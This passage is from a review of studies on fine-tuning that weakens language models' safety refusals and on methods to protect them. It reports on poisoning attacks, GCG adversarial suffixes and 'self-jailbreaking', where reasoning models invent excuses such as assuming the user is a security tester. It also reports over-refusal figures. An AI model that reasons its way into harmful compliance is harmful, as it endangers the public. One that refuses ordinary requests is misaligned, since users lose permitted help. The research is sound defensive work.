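| | TruthfulQA | 43.4 | 40.8 | 45.6 | 45.6 |
| TinyLlama 1B | Not refused | 100.0 | 97.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| | TruthfulQA | 37.4 | 36.7 | 37.0 | 35.5 |

TinyLlama refused nothing to begin with, so fine-tuning couldn't weaken its refusals. In the other two models, medical data weakened refusals most and legal data least, but all the changes were modest. Refusals and truthfulness didn't always change in the same direction. After training on legal or financial data, Llama chose more true answers but refused slightly less often.

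Paramkusham also trained the models on versions of the data with misleading or contradictory statements added. This had no consistent effect on refusals. Across both versions of the data, the share of requests that Gemma and Llama did not refuse rose by an average of 3.3 points.

The ranking of the subjects is uncertain. Training cut each example off at 512 tokens, and the legal texts were long, so some legal examples may have lost their answers. Most medical answers were a choice between options or a yes, no or maybe. A model that learned this format might answer a harmful request with a single letter, as some of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models did. The scoring method would count that as a failure to refuse, because it was based only on refusal phrases. Scores also varied by up to 8 points between seeds, so differences of one or two points mean little.

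The search for refusal phrases had already caused a large error. An earlier version of the study reported that legal training raised Llama's rate from 13.0% to 70.2%. But the model often wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, and the search recognised only straight ones. After Paramkusham corrected this, the rise was from 8.5% to 10.2%. The withdrawn figure still appears in a second conclusion at the end of the corrected paper.

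### Medical models in control of a robot

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested domain safety in a simulated hospital room. Each model controlled a robot by choosing from 11 skills, such as moving to a place or picking up an object. The model received 270 harmful instructions, including one to ignore an emergency alarm and another to give a patient someone else's medication. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

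The researchers compared the 14 medical models among the 72 tested with their general counterparts. Seven of the 14 violated the principles less often than their counterparts. On average, the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45).

The results differed by model family. The UltraMedical models were safer than their general counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at 4B but safer at 27B. Medical training therefore doesn't consistently raise or lower safety, and the developers' data and methods probably matter more than the subject. Shi and colleagues note that one UltraMedical model also went through rounds of training on comparisons between answers. That might explain its better result, but Nakao and Takemoto compared finished models, so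 they couldn't separate the causes.

Across all the models, instructions that resembled ordinary clinical commands, such as adjusting a device, were harder to refuse than instructions to destroy equipment or steal supplies. A test with only obviously criminal requests could miss this weakness.

A written reminder to behave responsibly lowered the average violation rate of the 17 least safe models only slightly, from 90.1% to 84.6%. It also made the 4B version of MedGemma refuse 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%, which would make the robot useless.

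### Mathematics, medicine and general instructions compared

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, compared the effects of fine-tuning a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on school maths problems (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedQA) or general instructions (OpenOrca). For each dataset, they used ordinary LoRA and RefusalGuard, their method for protecting refusals, in separate runs. They also tested both methods on Gemma-2-2B with the maths problems.

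The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered. Each range covers three sets of requests. Accuracy is for the task the model was trained on.

| Model | Training data | LoRA: harmful requests answered | RefusalGuard: harmful requests answered | LoRA: accuracy | RefusalGuard: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | 34.0–39.0 | 3.5–5.0 | 81.0 | 79.3 |
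| | Medicine | 33.0–38.0 | 4.0–5.2 | 79.2 | 77.5 |
| | General instructions | 34.5–39.5 | 4.8–5.5 | 82.7 | 80.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Maths | 39.0–46.0 | 5.0–7.0 | 78.0 | 74.3 |

In another test in the same paper, the untuned Llama model answered 7% of harmful requests. Ordinary LoRA raised that rate to more than 30% whether the model was tuned on maths, medicine or general instructions, and the rates for the three subjects differed by at most two percentage points on each set of requests.

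Other studies don't support a fixed rate for each subject. Springer and colleagues found that LoRA training on 100 maths problems left Llama-3.2-3B about as safe as before but made Qwen3-1.7B much less safe. Paramkusham found much smaller rises after medical training than Asif and Amiri did. The studies used different models, requests and ways of scoring answers, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Asif and Amiri don't report how much their results varied between training runs.

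### How RefusalGuard protects refusals

RefusalGuard leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains small modules that edit its hidden states instead. Before training, it finds a few directions in the hidden states that are linked to refusal. During training, it penalises edits that move the states along these directions and leaves other movement free. Training minimises

L_task + λ · average of |P(h̃ − h)|²

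L_task is the usual loss on the training task, and h and h̃ are a hidden state before and after the edit. P keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates and only the first affects refusal. An edit of (3, 4) has a penalty of 3² = 9, and the 4 adds nothing to it. Training can therefore shrink the first number while still using the second to learn the task.

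Unlike LoRA, RefusalGuard edits hidden states and adds the penalty. To separate the effects of these two changes, Asif and Amiri varied λ in the Llama model. At λ = 0, RefusalGuard still edits hidden states but applies no penalty.

| λ | Harmful requests answered (%) | Task score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 78.1 |
| 0.01 | 27 | 77.9 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 77.6 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 77.2 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 76.4 |
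| 0.5 | 7 | 74.9 |

Editing hidden states without the penalty was no safer than LoRA. With the strongest penalty, the rate returned to the untuned model's 7%, but the task score fell by 3.2 points. This is good evidence that the penalty itself preserves refusals, although Asif and Amiri don't say whether the training data in this test was harmless.

RefusalGuard's models were 1.7 to 3.7 points less accurate than LoRA's, so the comparison doesn't hold task performance equal. Such a small difference probably can't explain a roughly sevenfold or greater fall in harmful answers. But without the untuned models' accuracy, it isn't clear what share of the improvement from fine-tuning was lost with RefusalGuard. The safety tests also contained only harmful requests, so they don't show whether the models refused more harmless ones.

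The penalty applies only to hidden states the model produces on the training examples. It protects responses to harmful requests indirectly, by teaching the modules to make edits that avoid the refusal directions in general. This might work less well in languages where requests start closer to the refusal boundary.

### Reasoning that leads to compliance

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers usually train this ability on harmless maths, science or programming problems. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) found that models trained this way sometimes used their reasoning steps to justify answering requests they would otherwise have refused.

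They gave 313 harmful requests to publicly available reasoning models with 0.6B to 32B parameters and to the original models they were built from. The original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning models did so 60% to 95% of the time. For both groups, the cut-off for a harmful answer was only 2 on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe), so some of these answers may have been just mildly harmful.

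For example, one request was for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. The model's reasoning first identified the problem, then suggested that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and the model went on to help. In other cases, the reasoning treated the request as fiction or as a hypothetical question. Yong and Bach found excuses of this kind before 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. They found none of the most common excuse phrases in the training data of one of these models, s1.1, which contained only 1,000 examples.

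The models could still recognise harmful requests. When asked directly whether the requests were safe, they labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. Zhang and colleagues found a similar result in Llama-3-8B after other harmless training.

To test whether the excuses had an effect, the researchers regenerated the sentence containing the excuse in each of 102 cases until the excuse was gone. They compared two signals in the model's hidden states, one for willingness to comply and one for how harmful the request seemed. The original sentences raised the compliance signal by 3.1 on average and lowered the harm signal by 2.9. The replacements barely changed either. When the researchers strengthened the harm signal after an excuse, the model refused more often.

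This is fairly strong evidence that the excuses contribute to compliance. They can't be the whole explanation, because 40% to 80% of the harmful answers had no excuse before them. Some of the affected models were also trained only with reinforcement learning. Cho and colleagues found that such training largely preserved refusals, so its effect must depend on the model, the training or the test.

A small amount of safety data reversed most of the damage. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from its original Qwen model, adding as few as 50 examples of reasoning about harmful requests to the 1,000 ordinary ones. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its scores in maths and science. About 37% of its safe answers still followed reasoning that contained an excuse, so the training mostly stopped excuses from leading to harmful answers rather than removing the excuses.

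The effect of safety data depends on its content. Paramkusham trained Gemma-2 2B on 10,000 preferred answers from a general safety dataset, and the share of harmful requests the model didn't refuse rose from 1.5% to 24.5%. Most of the training answers were helpful replies rather than refusals.

### Selecting safer medical examples

In November 2026, Shi and colleagues proposed a way to choose medical training examples that make a model's advice safer. They started with 25,000 HealthCareMagic answers that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten and clinicians had checked. A separate pool of candidates contained 20,000 rewritten answers that no clinician had checked and 5,000 original answers with high harm ratings. The selection method didn't have access to the ratings.

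The method gives each candidate i a weight σᵢ and solves two problems, one inside the other, which is why it is called bilevel:

- Inner problem: find the model weights θ*(σ) that minimise (1/N) Σᵢ σᵢ ℓ(θ; zᵢ), the weighted loss on the N candidates.
- Outer problem: choose σ so that the resulting model has the lowest average loss on the clinician-checked answers.

A candidate should therefore get a large weight if training on it helps the model give safe answers. Solving the inner problem again after every change in σ would take too much computation, so the researchers update the model and the weights together. The model trains on both the checked answers and the candidates, and candidates it still predicts poorly get smaller weights. This shortcut may also reject safe examples because they are difficult.

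An extra term stops the weights from concentrating on a few examples. In a test on general instructions, an earlier method called SEAL put 42% of the total weight on 5% of the examples, which made the ranking of the rest unreliable. The new method put 13% of the weight on the same share of examples.

The researchers fine-tuned two models on the 80% of candidates with the largest weights. GPT-4 judged the models' answers to 466 risky patient questions, and the safe rate is the percentage of answers it judged safe. The health score measures how well medical answers meet criteria written by doctors.

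| Training examples | Llama-3.1-8B: safe rate | Llama-3.1-8B: health score | Qwen3-8B: safe rate | Qwen3-8B: health score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25,000 | 57.3 | 15.1 | 79.8 | 30.8 |
| Random 80% | 62.9 | 14.6 | 81.8 | 31.2 |
| 80% chosen by SEAL | 64.7 | 18.9 | 82.6 | 31.3 |
| 80% chosen by the new method | 69.3 | 19.0 | 85.6 | 31.8 |

The new method had the highest safe rate for both models without lowering the health score. Clinicians agreed with GPT-4's safety labels on 88.8% of the 480 answers they checked, so the measure is reasonably reliable.

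The size of the benefit is less certain. Removing a random fifth of the data raised Llama's safe rate by 5.6 points, more than the new method's 4.6-point lead over SEAL. All the runs used one seed, so part of that lead could be chance. High-risk answers made up exactly a fifth of the candidates, and the method removed a fifth, but a developer wouldn't normally know how much of a dataset to discard. Without results for the untuned models, the experiment shows which selection was safest but not whether any of them preserved the models' original safety.

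Shi and colleagues then combined the checked and selected examples with 50,000 unscreened answers from doctors. They varied the share of training data that came from the safer set while keeping the number of training steps fixed.

| Share from the safer set | Llama-3.1-8B: safe rate | Llama-3.1-8B: health score | Qwen3-8B: safe rate | Qwen3-8B: health score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 | 19.9 | 69.7 | 33.5 |
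| 50% | 55.6 | 21.3 | 78.5 | 34.2 |
| 100% | 74.7 | 19.8 | 86.3 | 33.0 |

Mixing the safer and unscreened answers equally improved both safety and medical quality compared with using the unscreened answers alone. Using only the safer set made advice safer still, and the health score fell just over a point from its peak. Safety and usefulness therefore didn't conflict much for medical advice. These tests don't measure general refusals, which could have risen or fallen.

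### Restoring refusals without retraining

Also in November 2026, Chhabra and colleagues described SPECTRA, a method for repairing a model after fine-tuning. It needs both the original and the tuned model, but no further training and no safety data from the subject area.

SPECTRA first computes a refusal direction r in the original model, which points from harmless to harmful requests like Hawkins and colleagues' safety direction. It then runs harmful requests through the tuned model and finds the main directions in the output of a chosen weight matrix W. Finally, it changes the matrix to

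W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

where Π keeps only the part of an output that lies along those main directions, and α sets the strength of the change. If the old output for some input was h, the new one is

h′ = h + α (rᵀ Π h) r

The edit pushes the hidden state towards refusal by an amount that increases with rᵀ Π h. This value should be large for harmful requests and close to zero for most harmless ones.

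The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the tuned models failed to refuse, before and after the repair. The last column gives the success rate of GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a request.

| Model | Subject | General requests | Requests in the subject | GCG attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Medicine | 0.0 → 0.0 | 28.8 → 11.6 | 31 → 6 |
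| | Law | 0.0 → 0.0 | 17.0 → 6.5 | 66 → 43 |
| | Finance | 0.0 → 0.0 | 8.5 → 7.1 | 62 → 47 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | Medicine | 1.0 → 0.0 | 20.0 → 5.4 | 36 → 0 |
| | Finance | 21.0 → 0.0 | 71.8 → 7.0 | 66 → 1 |

The repair helped most with the finance version of Gemma, which had been by far the least safe. It barely made the finance version of Llama safer on harmful financial requests. Chhabra and colleagues chose the strength of the edit and the number of directions separately for each model, so a developer with a new model would have to repeat that search.

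The edit had little effect on the models' subject knowledge. Scores on medical questions didn't change, and scores in law and finance rose or fell by about 3 points at most. The finance version of Gemma lost 5 points on a general reading test. Refusals of 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 points, but these instructions are an easy test for over-refusal. A better test would use harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as a nurse asking what dose of a drug would be fatal.

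In the medical version of Llama, fine-tuning weakened the refusal signal by about a quarter at the layer the researchers edited. Almost all of the loss came from earlier layers, so SPECTRA compensates for the damage without repairing those layers. If the damage differs between languages, an edit based on English requests may compensate too little for some languages.

SPECTRA is also unlikely to prevent dangerous advice like the reply to the root canal patient. That patient's question was harmless, so the edit would probably add almost no push towards refusal, and refusing wouldn't have been the right answer anyway. Preventing that kind of mistake requires better medical answers in the training data, which Shi and colleagues tried to provide.

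## Ways to keep refusals while fine-tuning

The two main ways to keep a model's refusals during fine-tuning are to add examples of refusals to the training data and to limit how far the weights move from those of the safety-trained model. When the rest of the data is harmless, adding a few dozen refusals has worked about as well as more complicated methods, but it may also make the model refuse more harmless requests.

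Some measures need no safety data. Kim and colleagues sharply reduced unsafe answers by choosing a better learning rate and batch size and by averaging weights. Developers can also filter out the riskiest training examples. They can combine these measures with either approach.

### What theory predicts

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analysed both approaches mathematically. Adding safety data means solving

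minimise over θ: L_task(θ) + λ · L_proxy(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, L_task is the loss on the new task, L_proxy is the loss on the added safety examples and λ sets how much they count. The examples are a proxy because developers who fine-tune another company's model rarely have its original safety data.

Limiting the weights means solving

minimise over θ: L_task(θ), subject to ‖θ − θₛ‖ ≤ ε

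where θₛ denotes the safety-trained weights and ε is the greatest distance the model may move from them.

When safety data are added to fine-tuning, the theory gives an upper bound on how much worse the tuned model does than an ideal model on the original safety data. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/λ. The rest depends on how much the added (proxy) data differ from the original safety data in prompts and answers, so raising λ can't make up for added examples that are unlike the originals.

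The cost to the task is at most

λ · Σₓ p(x) · KL(proxy answers to x ‖ task answers to x)

The sum covers only prompts x that occur in both datasets, and p(x) is how often x occurs in the proxy data. If a company's customer-service data share no prompts with the safety data, the sum is zero and the refusals do not reduce performance on the customer-service data. The datasets conflict when they give different answers to the same prompt. For example, a medical dataset might include an answer to a question about a fatal dose, while the safety data contain a refusal.

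The theorem describes what a sufficiently flexible model could achieve after perfect training, so its finding of no trade-off is too optimistic for real models. The proof assumes that a model can learn any answer to one prompt without changing its answers to others. But harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals because different prompts share the same weights.

The bound is also of little use for multilingual data. It measures difference by comparing exact prompts, so English safety examples and their Korean translations count as entirely different. In practice, refusals transfer between languages to some extent, so English examples can protect more than the bound suggests.

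If fine-tuning keeps the weights within a distance ε of their starting values, the safety loss can rise by at most Lₛε, where Lₛ is the steepest slope of the safety loss within that region. A smaller ε protects refusals better but leaves less room for learning. The theory also guarantees that the task loss falls by at least |g|²/(2L′) if ε is at least |g|/L′, where g is the task gradient at the start and L′ limits the curvature of the task loss.

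Experiments with Llama 2 matched these predictions but didn't measure refusals. Instead of safety data, Chen, Shen and colleagues used Orca, a set of general instructions with answers from GPT-4. Alpaca prompts with GPT-4 answers, used as a proxy for Orca, preserved performance on Orca better than the same prompts with answers from an older model. Learning to edit code conflicted with Orca less than learning from Alpaca, whose prompts are more like Orca's. Limiting changes to the weights preserved performance on Orca well but limited learning of the new task more than proxy data did.

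### How many safety examples are enough

The simplest protection is to add a small set of safety examples to the ordinary instructions used for fine-tuning. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) popularised this method and showed that it made open models much safer. With too many safety examples, however, the models began to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

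*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) tested which safety examples work best. The researchers used a classifier to sort the 2,483 examples from the earlier study by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. They then added 50 examples of one kind at a time to the training data and found that refusals of harmful requests improved safety most. Their method, behaviour-aware sampling, therefore chooses only these refusals, and one version takes an equal number from each category of harm.

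Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus different numbers of safety examples. In the table, the harm score runs from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severe), and the attack success rate is the percentage of disguised harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

| Safety examples added | Harm score, random examples | Harm score, balanced refusals | Attack success, random examples | Attack success, balanced refusals |
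|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 | about 58 | about 58 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7 | 46.9 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 38.7 | 31.4 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4 | 20.4 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4 | 11.9 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

Choosing the examples carefully helps, but the number of examples matters more. If we interpolate between the rows, about 114 balanced refusals give the same harm score as 150 random examples, so the method is about 1.3 times as data-efficient at that score. With 500 examples, the difference almost disappears.

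The paper's headline result is a 41% reduction in harm from very little extra data. This figure matches a single run with 100 added examples, which is 0.5% of the training set, although the abstract gives 0.05%. That run used a related method that picks refusals by their similarity to labelled examples of each kind of harm. The same method did slightly worse with 150 examples. With 100 examples, balanced refusals reduced the harm score by 33% and randomly chosen ones by 22%, both averaged over repeated runs.

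As Pham and colleagues added more safety examples, over-refusal rose and each added example helped less. Doubling the number of examples from 500 to 1,000 lowered the harm score by less than 0.1. Pham and colleagues therefore recommend a small, well-chosen set.

The main model appears to be the pretrained version of Llama 2. If so, it learned to refuse from the examples rather than keeping refusals it already had. In a smaller test on the safety-trained Llama 3, the harm score was 1.14 with 50 balanced refusals and 1.28 with 50 random examples, so the choice of examples probably matters for preserving refusals too.

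### Gradient surgery

When a developer mixes refusals into the training data, each update roughly adds the task gradient to the safety gradient. A strong task gradient can outweigh the safety gradient, making the model less likely to refuse. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by editing the task gradient before adding the two together, a technique called gradient surgery.

Each training step goes as follows:

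1. Calculate the task gradient g from a batch of ordinary examples and the safety gradient s from a batch of safety examples.
2. Calculate the dot product g · s. If it is zero or positive, leave g unchanged.
3. If it is negative, remove the part of g that opposes s: g′ = g − (g · s / |s|²) s.
4. Change the weights by −η(g′ + ρs), where η is the learning rate and ρ, normally 1, sets the weight of the safety gradient.

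Suppose a model has only two weights, with g = (1, −5) and s = (1, 1). The dot product is 1 − 5 = −4, so the gradients conflict. Since |s|² = 2, the correction is −4/2 = −2 times s, and g′ = (1, −5) + 2(1, 1) = (3, −3). This is perpendicular to s, because 3 − 3 = 0. Adding s gives (4, −2). With a learning rate of 0.01, the losses change by approximately these amounts:

| Update | Direction | Change in task loss | Change in safety loss |
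|---|---|---|---|
| Task gradient alone | (1, −5) | −0.26 | +0.04 |
| Task and safety gradients added | (2, −4) | −0.22 | +0.02 |
| Edited task gradient alone | (3, −3) | −0.18 | 0 |
| SafeGrad | (4, −2) | −0.14 | −0.02 |

Simply adding the gradients still raises the safety loss in this example. SafeGrad lowers it, but the model learns the task more slowly.

SafeGrad's safety loss is the KL divergence between the original and tuned models' next-word probabilities on harmful requests. Each example gives the model much more information than a written refusal would, because it includes the original model's probability for every possible next word. With ten safety examples, SafeGrad's unsafe rate was 4.6%, compared with 31.5% when the same method used ordinary training on written refusals. With twenty examples, the rate fell to 3.5%, and using up to 200 did not lower it further.

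Yi and colleagues designed SafeGrad for deliberately poisoned data. They mixed harmful examples into a sentiment-classification task and used Llama Guard to rate Gemma-3-4B's answers. With 5% poison, 34.9% of answers were unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning, 3.1% after mixing in safety examples and 3.3% after using SafeGrad. With 25% poison, the rate was 37.5% for mixing and 4.2% for SafeGrad. The theory of Chen, Shen and colleagues would predict this pattern, since the poisoned data contain answers to the same kinds of request that are refused in the safety examples. SafeGrad's average accuracy on the task was only 0.6 points below that of ordinary fine-tuning.

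Gradient surgery has much less to correct when the data are harmless. In that case, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients was 0.02, so they were almost perpendicular and didn't conflict on average. With entirely harmful data, the cosine was −0.16. Surgery also can't prevent damage from the curvature of the safety loss, because it uses only the slope. The KL divergence has no slope at the start of training, when the tuned and original models are identical, so SafeGrad can start correcting the model only after it has begun to drift. On harmless data, most of the protection therefore probably comes from adding s rather than editing g.

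### Keeping the weights in a safe region

AsFT, a method by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, needs no safety examples. It requires the weights of both the safety-trained model and the pretrained model it came from, which developers of open models often publish. The difference between the two gives an alignment direction d, which points from the pretrained model to the safety-trained one. Fine-tuning then minimises

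L_task + λ‖ΔW⊥‖²

where ΔW⊥ is the part of the weight change perpendicular to d. The penalty leaves movement along d free and discourages all other movement.

Yang and colleagues describe the safe region as a narrow basin. They moved the weights of three models along d and along directions found by training on harmful data, and measured how far the weights could move before safety dropped. Llama-2's weights could move 13 times as far along d as along the harmful direction. The ratios for Qwen-2 and Gemma-2 were 44 and 67.

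When 10% of the training data for a news-classification task was harmful, AsFT lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's unsafe rate from 17.6% to 4.0% without reducing its accuracy. On school maths problems with the same share of harmful data, the unsafe rate fell from 56.0% to 14.4%, and accuracy rose from 23.8% to 26.0%. When the news data were entirely harmless, the unsafe rate after ordinary fine-tuning was only 2.4%. AsFT did no better there than mixing in safety examples, since both lowered the rate to 1.6%.

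The basin may matter less to AsFT's success than the paper suggests. If d is a single direction in a space with millions or billions of dimensions, penalising all movement perpendicular to it is almost the same as penalising all movement. The researchers found that penalising only movement along d didn't make the model safer, but fine-tuning may hardly move the weights in that direction anyway. A penalty on all movement would have been a more useful comparison. If it worked equally well, AsFT would mainly be a way of keeping the weights close to θₛ.

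RefusalGuard's penalty, by contrast, covers only a few directions linked to refusal, which leaves the model more freedom to learn.

### SafeGrad and mixing compared in Korean

Nikkumbh and colleagues tested two of these methods in their main Tiny Aya experiment, which used harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. The safety examples were 47 of the untuned model's refusals: 18 in English, 13 in Korean and 16 in Chinese.

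SafeGrad used a few of the refusals at every training step, for about 684 uses in total. Mixing one copy of each refusal into the data gave 141 uses over three passes, and mixing in five copies gave 705, so five copies are the fairer comparison with SafeGrad.

The table shows averages over two seeds, leaving out the one whose results the team had seen before setting the comparison rules. Flagged and over-refusal rates are percentages, and the task score runs from 1 to 7.

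| Training | Korean answers flagged | Over-refusal in English | Over-refusal in Korean | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 9.6 | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| Ordinary | 17.2 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| SafeGrad | 8.9 | 9.8 | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| Refusals mixed in once | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.4 | 5.9 |
| Refusals mixed in five times | 6.2 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 5.9 |

Every method removed most of the rise in flagged answers. Five copies lowered the Korean rate 2.7 points further than SafeGrad (95% interval 0.5 to 5.2), but the model refused 5.2 points more of the harmless English requests. One copy did about as well as SafeGrad in Korean and caused almost as much over-refusal in English as five copies. The choice between five copies and SafeGrad depends on whether a developer worries more about harmful answers or needless refusals.

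No human read the repaired models' answers. The guard had overestimated the original rise in Korean, and it may also overestimate the benefit of mixing, because mixing trains the model to use plain refusal phrases that a guard can easily detect. This could explain part of a 2.7-point difference.

The refusals also came from the same collection as the test requests, although the requests were different. On the team's second set of requests, from another collection, SafeGrad reduced the Korean rise from 10.5 points to about 3.3, and five copies reduced it to about 2.0. Both repairs therefore work beyond the original test.

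The protection may spread to other languages. None of the 47 refusals was in Swahili, yet the SafeGrad model's refusal rate on harmful Swahili requests was 4.6 points higher than the untuned model's. Ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, had weakened refusals in Swahili.

The team also tried both repairs on the news-summary task, where fine-tuning had succeeded. Summaries improved about as much with either repair as with ordinary training, and the model kept more of its refusals. The Korean flagged rate rose 4.5 points after ordinary training and 2.2 points after SafeGrad, and it fell 1.1 points when training included five copies of the refusals. The changes with the two repairs could be due to chance. Both repairs also reduced the loss of general ability from 0.45 points to less than 0.2.

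SafeGrad doesn't always keep over-refusal low. On Granite, it lowered the Korean flagged rate to 15.1%, slightly below the untuned model's rate, but the model refused 22% to 25% of harmless English requests, up from 9.6% before tuning. The team didn't try mixing on Granite.

### Training a separate safety patch

Developers can also train refusals in a separate step and keep the resulting weights separate from the rest of the model. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained a LoRA patch on 4,000 harmful requests with safe answers. The patch reduced the success rate of one set of disguised attacks on Qwen2.5-7B from 40.1% to 7.8%, while the model's score on a maths test fell only from 71.2 to 70.2.

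Training all the weights on the same examples stopped almost every attack but damaged the models' other abilities far more than LoRA did. Qwen's maths score fell to 60.4, and Llama-3.1-8B's score on a knowledge test dropped from 54.5 to 9.3, compared with 53.5 under LoRA. Mou and colleagues suggest that LoRA does less damage because its changes are largely perpendicular to the directions the model already uses. LoRA also limits how much the model can change, which may be enough to explain the difference. Mistral-7B still lost about 6% of its knowledge score with LoRA.

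These models had not already lost their refusals through fine-tuning. The experiment shows that a patch can add refusals with few resources, but a developer would still have to check that the patch works alongside changes made for another task.

### Safety training in 44 languages

A few dozen refusals can protect a model only if it already refuses well, and many models don't refuse well in every language. In October 2026, Neuwinger and colleagues released MSAFETEMP, a collection of more than a million harmful and harmless prompts for training models to refuse in 44 languages.

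Producing such data is difficult because language models often refuse to translate harmful requests. The researchers therefore removed the harmful words before translation. For example, a request for instructions to make an illegal drug becomes a template about making an unnamed substance. A model can translate the template safely, and the researchers then fill the gap with something harmful, such as a drug, or harmless, such as soap. The resulting pairs of requests have almost the same wording but different correct responses, which should help a model learn to refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.

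They trained several models on about 208,000 refusals, 201,000 helpful answers to harmless requests and 1.85 million general instructions, or on a smaller sample of the same mixture. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. For Apertus-8B, 91% of the answer pairs concerned harmless requests, so this step mainly taught it not to refuse them.

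The table shows results for three models that had already gone through safety training. Except for the English column, the safety figures are averages over 60 languages. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal, all languages | Over-refusal, English | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | None | 10.3 | 10.3 | 20.8 | 63.3 |
| | Supervised | 3.0 | 13.4 | 10.2 | 50.3 |
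| | Supervised and preference | 1.4 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 51.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 15.9 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 84.0 |
| | Supervised | 1.7 | 14.1 | 6.4 | 67.9 |
| | Supervised and preference | 2.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 68.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | None | 21.5 | 2.7 | 10.3 | 83.0 |
| | Supervised | 4.3 | 28.4 | 10.3 | 75.6 |
| | Supervised and preference | 2.9 | 19.8 | 10.1 | 76.2 |

Unsafe answers fell sharply in all three models. They also fell in the 16 test languages that weren't in the training data, where unsafe rates after training were at most 1.2 points higher than in the trained languages. This is good evidence that models can learn to refuse in a language without seeing safety examples in it.

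The effect on over-refusal was much less consistent. Apertus refused fewer harmless requests, while Olmo's average rate rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. Olmo's English rate barely changed, so an English test would have missed the problem. Llama's rate on these requests returned almost to its starting level, but on another over-refusal test it rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. Some of this may be less serious than it looks, because many of the extra refusals after supervised training were partial or hedged answers, and the researchers estimate that about a fifth of the requests in the other test are actually harmful.

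Mathematics declined most among the general abilities, with scores falling by 12 points in Apertus, 15.5 in Llama and 7 in Olmo. Llama also lost 8 points on a knowledge test. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general instruction data is responsible, and one of their results supports this. When they trained the pretrained version of Apertus-v1.5 on the whole mixture, its maths score fell from 67.6 to 58.0, but with the safety data alone it fell only to 66.8. In the older Apertus-8B, however, the score fell by about 5 points in both cases.

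The study doesn't test whether the new refusals would survive later fine-tuning on harmless data. Hsiung and colleagues found that models with more safety training kept more of their refusals, so the new refusals may last longer. A developer would probably still need to mix some refusal examples into the data used to adapt the model.

### What the methods cost

The comparison below is only a rough guide, because the methods have different aims and nobody has tested them all on the same model and data.

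| Method | Extra data | Extra computation | Loss of task performance | Languages tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-aware sampling | 100 to 150 refusals per 20,000 examples | Less than 1% more examples | Helpfulness stable | English |
| Own refusals, five copies | 47 refusals | 12% more training steps | None detected beyond ordinary fine-tuning | English, Korean, Chinese, Swahili |
| SafeGrad | 20 to 100 safety examples | From 14% more time to 3.8 times the memory and time | 0.6 points in sentiment classification | Ten |
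| AsFT | None, but needs the pretrained weights | A penalty at every step | None on average | English |
| LoRA safety patch | 4,000 safety examples | A separate training run | Under 2% in Qwen and Llama, up to 6% in Mistral | English |
| MSAFETEMP | Up to 2.26 million examples, including general instructions | Training on 128 GPUs | 7 to 15.5 points in maths | 60 |

SafeGrad's reported overhead varies so much partly because researchers run and measure it differently. Yi and colleagues kept a second copy of the model to compute the KL divergence and measured memory multiplied by time. Nikkumbh and colleagues obtained the original model by switching off the LoRA matrices, used only four refusals per step and measured time alone. A version that trains on written refusals needed about half as much memory and time in Yi and colleagues' tests, but its unsafe rate was 11.7% instead of 4.4%.

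For a company with harmless data and a model that already refuses well in its customers' languages, mixing in a few dozen of the model's own refusals is a sensible first choice. It doesn't change the training method, and so far more complicated methods have shown a clear advantage mainly on poisoned data. The company would need to measure over-refusal in every language it serves, because even one copy of 47 refusals made Tiny Aya refuse noticeably more harmless requests. If customers could add harmful examples to the data, SafeGrad or AsFT would be a better choice, though the evidence that they protect against poisoned data comes from English.
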